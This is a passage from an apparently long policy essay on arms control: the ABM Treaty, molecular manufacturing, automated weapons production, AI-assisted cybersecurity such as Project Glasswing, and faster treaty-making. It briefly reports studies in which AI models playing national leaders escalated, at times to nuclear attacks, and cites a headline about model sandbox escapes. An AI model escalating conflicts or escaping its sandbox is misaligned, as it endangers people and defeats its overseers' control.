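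Limits on interceptors would be easier to check, since other countries can watch launch sites and satellites, but it would be harder to agree on a number. The United States wants enough interceptors to stop North Korea's missiles, while China wants few enough that its missiles that survived a first strike would get through. As North Korea builds more missiles, the range of numbers that could satisfy both governments shrinks. Pimpale also doubts that a leading state would sign a treaty that helps only its rival. But the leader would gain too, because a rival that trusts its own deterrent has less reason to launch on warning.

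No inspector could verify a limit on software that searches satellite images. Decoys and better hiding places seem more promising than such a limit, and a state can adopt them without anyone else's agreement.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, reduced to one site in 1974, and banned defences based in space. The treaty was possible because the two sides' nuclear forces were roughly level and each could defeat the other's defences cheaply by adding warheads. Soviet defences around Moscow had already encouraged the United States to put several warheads on each missile. The treaty also needed no inspectors, because missile defence relied on huge radars that took years to build. American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation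 in 1989.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it prevented defence against terrorists and rogue states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after the required six months' notice. The next day, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon and other new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal, although the United States then had only 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles.

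Some of the conditions of 1972 still hold. Warheads and decoys remain cheaper than interceptors, and satellites can still see large construction projects. But China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, New START has expired, and the United States now wants the space-based defences that the ABM Treaty banned. If Washington concludes from flight tests or costs that interceptors in orbit will not work well, it would lose less by limiting them, but it would also have less to offer Moscow and Beijing in return.

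## Molecular manufacturing and automated mass production of weapons

The ABM Treaty could cap interceptors partly because neither side could exceed the cap quickly. A cap would be much less useful if a state could produce a new arsenal in months. Molecular manufacturing, which would build products by fixing molecules in place one at a time, might make that possible. So might ordinary factories in which robots do all the work, including building more factories.

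### Three meanings of nanotechnology

Most of what people call nanotechnology is already on sale. It consists of materials and devices with features no larger than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as the particles in some sunscreens. Altmann expected it to give armed forces lighter armour, smaller sensors and much better computers.

In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a more radical idea, atomically precise manufacturing. Machines would press reactive molecules together at chosen points, so that a computer could control the position of every atom in the product. Drexler later described a desktop factory in which conveyors and arms of many sizes would join small parts into larger ones.

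Self-copying machines make more of themselves from raw materials, as bacteria do. A desktop factory of the kind Drexler described could do this, and so could a large complex of mines, power plants and robot workshops.

Atomically precise manufacturing would probably need some form of copying to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and one arm placing a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Finishing in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms, and the only plausible way to make so many is to have arms build other arms. Starting from one arm, the number would have to double 44 times.

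### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Living cells show that molecular machines can build complicated things. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the right order. Drexler argues that molecular machines could have high output because they are so small. An arm a millionth as long completes its movement in a millionth of the time if its tip moves at the same speed. Shrinking a factory's moving parts a millionfold would therefore multiply its output per kilogram by a million. A plant that makes its own weight in goods every twelve days would then make that amount about once a second, although friction, heat and errors would reduce this rate.

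The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley thought such machines were impossible. He and Drexler argued about it in letters that Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley's first objection was that controlling every atom in a reaction would take many tiny "fingers". These fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction site, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together.

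Smalley then argued that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, and that the enzymes we know work in water, where nobody can make a silicon crystal or steel. He said that pushing two molecules together in a vacuum would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably. Drexler answered that engineers would choose reactions that do work, and that holding molecules in position prevents most unwanted encounters.

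Experiments published in 2026 settle part of this dispute. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, stand single molecules upright on a silicon surface and use them as tools. They move a flat silicon chip towards one of these molecules in tiny steps, with no voltage applied, until the two bond, and then pull the chip away. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to leave pairs of carbon atoms on the chip. The researchers arranged nine pairs in an X, and elsewhere lengthened pairs into chains of four atoms. Between 84 and 97 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the step.

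Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used a similar tool on bare silicon. It left carbon behind in only 54 per cent of attempts. They redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

These reactions took place in a vacuum without enzymes, so Smalley was wrong to think that precise chemistry always needs a liquid. Most of his other doubts remain. The list of reliable reactions is still short, the carbon work was done at −269 °C, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself.

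Errors also accumulate: if each step works 93 per cent of the time and nobody repairs mistakes, nine steps in a row succeed only about half the time. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) suggests that this kind of assembly could produce a cube ten nanometres wide fairly quickly. A silicon cube of that size has about 50,000 atoms. To have an even chance of placing them all correctly without repairs, a machine could average only one mistake in about 72,000 steps. Blue and colleagues removed some stray atoms afterwards, which is a first form of repair.

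AI has helped the biological route more. Drexler suggested in 2003 that engineers could start with molecular machines that work in liquid and use them to build more capable ones. Designing proteins for such machines used to be extremely difficult, but AI now does much of that work. In 2025, David Baker's laboratory in Seattle reported AI-designed enzymes that carry out a multi-step reaction. These proteins still work in water, however, and none is a programmable assembler. Faster protein design shortens the early part of Drexler's route, but it doesn't show that the later parts are possible.

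### Why a small lead could be dangerous

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argued that self-copying production would make it very hard for roughly equal rivals to stay at peace. Gubrud thought a molecular factory might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. At that speed, the 44 doublings in the earlier example would take eleven hours. A country that started fifteen minutes late would have half as many weapons as its rival, and Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

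If both sides' factories double at the same rate, the advantage of the side that starts first is

2^(head start / doubling time)

With a doubling time of six months, a one-year head start gives a fourfold advantage.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-month head start | Advantage from a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 4 |
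| 1 month | 2 | 4,096 |

The ratio stays constant while both sides grow at the same rate, but it increases if one side grows slightly faster. After five years, factories that double every five months will have outgrown factories that double every six months by a factor of four.

The leader's advantage ends when it runs out of materials or energy and its rival catches up. This adds to the danger, because the leader may feel it has to use its advantage before losing it. The side that is behind has a reason to start production secretly, and each side has a reason to start before the other.

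Gubrud also thought the weapons themselves would give an advantage to the side that struck first. In the oceans and in space, huge numbers of small machines from both sides would be mixed together. An attacker that hit all of the enemy's machines at once could destroy many before they responded, and this advantage would be greater the closer together the two forces were.

A fourfold advantage in drones is little use against a country that can still destroy an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons. Gubrud accepted that nuclear weapons would deter attack for a long time, and doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. But he expected fear of a rival's lead to start an arms race anyway, and thought that mass-produced interceptors and shelters for whole populations could eventually weaken nuclear deterrence.

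His conclusion depends heavily on the doubling time. If production doubles every two and a half years, a country that is a year behind produces only about a quarter less than its rival, which is hardly a reason to start a war. Doubling in minutes or hours would leave no time for diplomacy, but no experiment has come close to showing that such speeds are possible.

### Runaway replicators

Public fears about molecular manufacturing have centred on an accident rather than on deliberate use as a weapon. In 1986 Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints the passage. This scenario became known as the grey goo problem, though Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, prefers the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's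 living things.

By 2004 Drexler considered the fear of runaway replicators a distraction. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarised a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix, which found that manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient with machines that do not copy themselves. A runaway replicator would have to fit everything it needed to move around, protect itself, store its own instructions, digest whatever it found and build copies from it into a tiny device. A factory fed with purified chemicals needs no mobility or digestion, so nobody would create such a replicator by accident. Drexler and Phoenix did not claim that physics rules one out, and someone might still build one deliberately.

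Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from competition between states. He seems right, because Gubrud's arms race requires only factories that work as intended, whereas a grey goo accident would need machines with abilities that are useless in manufacturing.

### Ordinary factories run by robots

Gubrud pointed out that his argument does not depend on molecular machines. Any fully automated production system could in principle copy itself, though much more slowly. During the Cold War, the number of available workers limited how many weapons a country could make, and workers also get tired or refuse. Robots and capable AI would largely remove that limit.

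*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two rough estimates of how fast such an economy could grow. In one, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories grows by 75% every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years. The other estimate assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces workers paid $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock, it does the work of five people, worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. If owners spend all the income on more robots, the number of robots doubles in about that time.

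The factory estimate is more convincing than the robot estimate, which assumes that robots can already do the work of skilled people and that their work stays just as valuable when there are millions of them. The robot estimate also measures how soon owners could afford more robots, not how soon anyone could build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually be much faster, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. This shows that complicated things can multiply quickly, but flies, unlike robots and factories, don't depend on industrial plants such as steelworks that also have to be built.

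Arsenals have grown this quickly before. The United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, doubling roughly every 20 months. Gubrud thought the country could have made hundreds of thousands with conventional technology. Automation would lower the cost and increase the number that could be built, and he could easily imagine arsenals of millions. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals many times larger. Some climate scientists think today's arsenals are already large enough to cause one.

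Drone arsenals could grow even more easily because drones need no uranium or plutonium. A country that makes 100,000 drones a month and doubles its output every six months would make about 100 million a month after five years. Even if the defender's supply of interceptors grew just as fast and they still stopped nine drones in ten, about a thousand times as many drones would get through as at the start.

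### When limits on numbers stop working

Suppose a treaty allows two rivals 1,000 missiles each, and one has factories that can make 500 a month. If it starts cheating, and the other takes three months to notice and three more to respond, the other will face 4,000 missiles, even if the cheater had fully complied until then. A limit on numbers works only if building a dangerous surplus takes longer than noticing it and responding.

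Negotiators can try to limit how quickly a state could build weapons if it abandoned an agreement. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted the country's centrifuges and uranium stock so that it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. The same approach could work for nuclear warheads in an automated economy, as long as they require enriched uranium or plutonium. It would be much harder to apply to drones, because a factory that makes delivery drones could switch to military ones, and a state could keep the designs ready without building any weapons. Inspectors would then have to examine ordinary industry, which could expose secrets, a risk that has blocked earlier agreements.

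Gubrud still thought some limits could be verified, because mass production needs large facilities and great quantities of material and energy. He wanted states to allow monitoring on their territory before a confrontation began, since few would accept it during one.

### How well people have foreseen new weapons

In a 2005 study, Altmann estimated when about thirty military uses of nanotechnology might arrive. When he reviewed the estimates in 2017, he found about a third of them roughly right and postponed the rest by five to ten years.

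He had expected swarms of small Earth-watching satellites to arrive between 2010 and 2025, and the American company Planet was operating more than a hundred by 2017. He had also expected metal-free guns and battlefield sensors smaller than a millimetre by about 2015, but neither is known to be in wide use. Some of his estimates were too broad to be proved wrong, such as his range for advanced military AI, which started within five years and had an upper limit he could not estimate.

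Defence planners are safer expecting a weapon too early than too late, though repeated false alarms make people stop listening. But Altmann's forecasts covered a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI made that research ten times faster, a delay of five to ten years would shrink to between six months and a year.

In 2017 Altmann saw no reason to change his list of likely uses or his choice of the eight most dangerous, though broad categories are easier to predict than dates. The small weapon that has mattered most in Ukraine, a cheap drone built from hobby parts, relies little on nanotechnology. But one of Altmann's proposals would have covered many of these drones, because it would have banned nearly all mobile machines below a size limit of between 20 and 50 centimetres, whatever technology they used.

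Rules of this kind can cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so it covered the Soviet Union's secret Novichok nerve agents even though they were not added to its lists until 2020. But inspections depend on those lists, and members did not have to declare the agents until they were listed.

Governments could also track how much automated industry a rival has, which would show how much it could build even if they didn't know what it was building. This would be a crude warning sign, because any booming economy would trigger it, and it would miss weapons that need hardly any production, such as pathogens and software.

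## Software attacks, and giving defenders early access to AI

Software weapons require almost no manufacturing, and AI systems can already both break into programs and repair them. Cybersecurity is therefore the field where people can best compare AI-assisted attack and defence using measurements instead of forecasts.

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that someone can use to steal data or take control. A researcher who finds one usually reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. They check the report, write a repair and publish it as an update, which the owner of each computer then has to install. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair is available. The exposure window for each computer lasts from when an attacker learns of the flaw until the owner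 installs the update.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster and can often write a fix, but it has done much less to speed up checking bug reports and installing updates.

### AI in security contests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams had built systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted (77 per cent) and repaired 43 (61 per cent). A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and DARPA says the teams supplied 11 repairs for such flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, which used a different set of programs, the systems had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws,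 The Record reported.

Nobody was attacking the programs during this contest, and no business depended on them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) came closer to real conditions with 23 live matches between teams of AI agents. Both teams had identical computers with security flaws, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own computer and break into the other team's.

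| Result | Share of 46 team results |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender did so and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did so, kept services running and let nobody in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only on the easiest measure, and they had the administrator's password to their own computer, while attackers started with only a network address. The 46 results may have been too few to detect a real difference on the stricter measures. Both sides used a 2025 model, and the most common outcome was that neither team captured anything. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software. Still, the fall from 54 to 24 per cent points to a real difficulty, because a hospital cannot use a repair that shuts down its records system.

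### Flaws found and flaws repaired in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

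Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Many reports were only a few weeks old, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair. But some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The gap between findings and fixes has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The ledger probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

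VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and is openly critical of the project, also raises doubts about the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor flaws. By contrast, when security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the model's more serious findings in the spring, about 91 per cent were real. Curl alone is a poor guide to thousands of programs, but volunteers have to spend time on false reports as well as real ones. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says backlogs have forced programmes that accept such reports, including curl's, to close.

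Companies can repair flaws faster when the code is their own. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to repair more than 2,100 flaws. People still have to review AI-written repairs, which can introduce new flaws.

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attackers rarely use ordinary flaws either. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) compared 248,176 published flaws with the 1,656 on the US government's list of flaws used in real attacks, a ratio of 0.7 per cent. One would also expect a low number if defenders had found the flaws first.

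### How quickly attackers and owners react

The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks started an average of three days after the flaw became public, and 71 per cent of the attacks it tracked began within a week (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports a similar 63 per cent within a week for 332 flaws. Google's security researchers measured an average of 63 days in 2018. The average has since become negative (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*), which means that many attacks now begin before a repair exists.

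Heaton's figures look very different, with a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed use by attackers. But the government list he used began only in 2021, so older flaws appear to have been exploited late even if attackers used them at once. Attackers also keep using old flaws for years because so many computers are never patched.

Organisations repair software flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them, and in 2025 they fell further behind. Verizon found that the more than 13,000 organisations it studied fully repaired 26 per cent of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days, according to CyberScoop. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of nine days, but this figure seems to count each repair on each machine separately, and 35 per cent of cases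 were still open after four weeks. Organisations made more repairs than ever, but the number of cases had grown nearly eightfold in four years. In health care, updates take 491 days on average, according to an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*.

Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw three days after it becomes public, and an organisation finishes its repairs 43 days after. The organisation is exposed for 40 days. Its exposure would grow by only three days if AI let attackers start immediately, whereas it would fall by more than 20 days if AI halved the repair time.

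Verizon's researchers blame the recent rise in such attacks more on slow patching than on AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse (CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*). Rapid7 found that AI had an operational role in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked, and people still chose the targets. Investigators may not always notice when an attacker has used AI, so the true share could be higher.

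### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to become less safe even if the best defenders become safer. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, run old software, have few security staff and often spend more on security only after an attack. In a British survey, 40 per cent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had trained staff in security during the past year.

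Neglecting security was sometimes reasonable, because some companies were not worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small company takes $5,000 of a skilled criminal's time and earns $2,000 on average. Criminals will leave the company alone, however weak its defences. If AI cuts the cost to $500, attacking that company and thousands like it becomes profitable. Attacks carried out by AI may also show fewer of the personal habits, such as reusing code, that investigators use to identify many attackers.

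Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best companies will not be enough, because attackers will be able to use new flaws sooner. Businesses may still spend too little on security, since they rarely pay for the harm to customers whose data they lose. Large providers protect some of these customers by updating phones and online services, but many companies also run their own software, which no provider will update for them.

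### Old encryption keys

People can keep using a defence long after they know it is weak, as they have with encryption keys. RSA, an encryption system devised in 1977, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the owner's messages or forge their signature. In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of such numbers as a challenge, as Scientific American recounts.

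The factoring record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored RSA-260 (PrimePages, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026). RSA-260 has 862 bits, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*. Lu gave few details of his method when he announced the result.

Breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 80 times as much computing as factoring RSA-260, by the standard estimate of how the work grows. NIST, the American standards agency, told federal agencies to stop signing with keys of this length after 2013, and using longer keys takes little extra work. Some email systems and older devices still use the short keys, though their owners have had more than a decade to replace them. Replacing a key now does not protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied.

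### Adaptation buffers

Defenders have more time to prepare if they get a new AI capability before attackers do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can train staff, improve software and plan for recovery.

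The buffer ends because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching an older model costs much less. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that better chips and methods let the richest developers reach a capability first and many others reach it later. If the cost falls by a factor of k each year, a capability that first costs C comes within a budget of B after

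log(C / B) / log(k) years

If the cost of an AI capability falls tenfold each year, then after three years someone with $100,000 can afford what first cost $100 million. With a thirtyfold annual fall, this takes about two years. The delay ends immediately if someone steals or publishes the original model.

Toner opposes trying to permanently prevent the spread of dangerous AI. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that real nuclear controls were expensive but at least somewhat enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add that restrictions on AI become less practical as more developers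 appear, and also block useful work.

Toner supports short delays before release, and better forecasts so that defenders can start earlier. She accepts that this may fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking.

### Early access in practice

Project Glasswing is a large trial of giving defenders early access to AI. Anthropic's launch announcement (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without safeguards. Toner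 notes that openly available models have trailed the leading ones by months or years.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Glasswing's partners had little or no head start. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

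In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security workers. It tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 cyber tasks. They blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 at the lowest level of vetted access. At the next level, for people authorised to test defences by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it is better at finding flaws. Vetted defenders can therefore keep a lead even as older capabilities spread, if they get each new model first.

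Early access helped most where an organisation had staff to act on the results, as Mozilla did. In open-source projects, seven months of early access produced many findings but few confirmed repairs. Anthropic is now supporting a scheme that helps maintainers process reports, which may do more good than finding more flaws.

Some object that early access is unfair to defenders outside the programme, who "inherit the threat model without the tool", as HaystackID puts it. Many of the first partners were rich technology companies, the kind that Murphy and Stone worry about least. Repairs to shared software also help outsiders, but only those who install them. Admitting more organisations would be fairer, but each new one is another place where someone could steal access to the model. The lists of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to a thief.

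It is also unclear who should decide which defenders get early access. Anthropic chose the partners itself, and Schneier complains that the company asks people to trust its results while withholding the details. Some secrecy is necessary until owners have installed patches, but it also makes it hard to check claims that help Anthropic sell its models.

The government can also overrule the company. On 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model on general release with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a complete shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026),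 the government's letter gave no details. The company believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, and said that the software flaws found by using it were minor and that other public models could find them. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. By October it was offering vetted users a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

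### What carries over to physical weapons

Early access can work similarly for physical defences that depend on software. The makers of DNA screening programs fixed a weakness before researchers published it, and armies can update the software in drones and jammers within weeks.

Physical defences take longer to deploy than software patches. A vaccine has to be tested, produced and given to each person, while a city needs interceptors, shelters or air filters. Mozilla could repair its browser within weeks, but a new high-tech factory can take years to build, so a buffer of six to twelve months could end before it opened. Work on physical defences therefore has to begin when people can foresee a capability, before any model has it. For biology, Toner argued that the buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

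Looking for weaknesses is also more dangerous in biology. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once owners install the fix, but a design for a deadlier pathogen remains dangerous until people everywhere are protected against it. Giving many laboratories early access to a model that can produce such designs would increase the risk of a leak, even if they all intended to work on defences.

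## Making arms control faster

Arms control treaties involve several steps, each with its own causes of delay. Someone has to notice the need for a rule and draft one. Governments then negotiate the text and ratify it, inspectors check compliance, and members amend the rules as weapons change. AI could greatly shorten some of these steps, and better treaty design could shorten others.

### Noticing the need

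The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent board of scientists who advise the OPCW, the organisation that carries it out, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has none. A permanent board saves the time needed to recruit experts after an alarm, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that in 2011 the board looked into reports of Novichok nerve agents but could not confirm them. The convention's members took no action until someone used a Novichok agent in 2018.

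*Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements* (Spedding, 2024) proposes public groups to monitor particular technologies. Spedding reviewed 22 trends and expected few sudden changes in nuclear weapons, because most of the relevant advances come in small steps that outsiders can follow. That finding is less reassuring for software and biology, where a small team may not need to build anything visible.

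A treaty can also give members a place to discuss new weapons as they appear. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) explains that under New START, either side could raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a permanent joint commission. Diplomats therefore did not have to agree on a forum first, but neither side had to accept a limit on the new weapon.

### Drafting

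Drafting is seldom the slowest part of making a treaty. Negotiators wrote the 1963 test ban in ten days, after years of argument about what it should contain. States can save more time by first agreeing on a framework treaty, which sets out aims and procedures, and adding detailed protocols later. The 1985 Vienna Convention set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol only thirty months later. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is also a framework treaty, and its members needed only four half-days for the text on blinding lasers. But they have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without agreeing on a protocol, because any member can block one.

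A weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* examines six treaties, including the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons, and finds that each followed a less restrictive agreement. But the landmine ban came 17 years after the first protocol on mines.

AI can write treaty language in seconds, but it may be more useful for finding loopholes. The delegates who banned gas shells in 1899 did not foresee that an army would release gas from canisters. Negotiators could ask an AI model for a hundred ways to use a weapon without violating a draft treaty, then close the loopholes that matter. But their opponents could use the same list to decide which loopholes to defend.

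### Bargaining

A treaty negotiation with ten disputed points and three possible outcomes for each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible deals. Software can score all of them quickly and pick out those that both sides should prefer to no treaty. But the scores depend on what each government wants, which it has good reason to hide.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people find common ground. In an experiment that Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Science* in 2024, small groups of British people discussed divisive political questions. Participants preferred a group statement written by AI to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. However, unlike states negotiating arms control, they had no military secrets to protect or rivals to fear.

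AI simulations of rival governments look less reliable. Fujimoto and Benz describe work by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five AI models play national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. AI has advanced a lot since these studies, but a foreign ministry would still need evidence that a simulated rival behaves like the real one.

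Governments can also make commitments on their own before negotiating an agreement. In April 2022, five months after a Russian test left at least 1,500 pieces of debris in orbit, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly called on all states to make this promise, with 155 voting in favour, SpaceNews reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* records that nine voted against, including Russia and China. India, which has also destroyed a satellite, abstained.

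This was quick for a type of weapon that had gone 63 years without a treaty. The promise is also easy to check, because other countries can track the debris from a destructive test. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 such tests since 1968, which left more than 6,300 pieces of debris.

But states give up little by making the pledge. It does not cover developing the weapons or using them in war, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that states can demonstrate the same technology in missile defence tests. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but no law requires this restraint. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged operating weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). A new UN working group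 on space weapons spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing about procedure (Raju 2026, in *Space security governance*), and in July 2026 delegates were still divided over what to regulate.

Unilateral steps have worked quickly when both leaders were willing. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Neither side could inspect what the other had done. Gorbachev had less success when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

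Péczeli concludes that informal commitments are quicker, cheaper and easier to adapt than treaties. But they usually lack verification, and governments can easily drop them.

A temporary moratorium requires less commitment than a permanent ban and gives people time to write rules. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safety, and the US government issued guidelines in June 1976. But a moratorium can end before the parties agree on what should follow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with dozens of explosions.

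### Ratifying

The 1963 test ban took effect 66 days after its signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, took effect more than four years after it opened for signature. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several refuse.

Negotiators can avoid some of this delay by requiring fewer ratifications, or by letting states apply a treaty provisionally. Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. By June 2014 it had handed over all the chemicals it had declared, but it had not declared everything. AI could help legislators understand a treaty, but in the United States two-thirds of the senators voting would still have to support it.

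### Verifying

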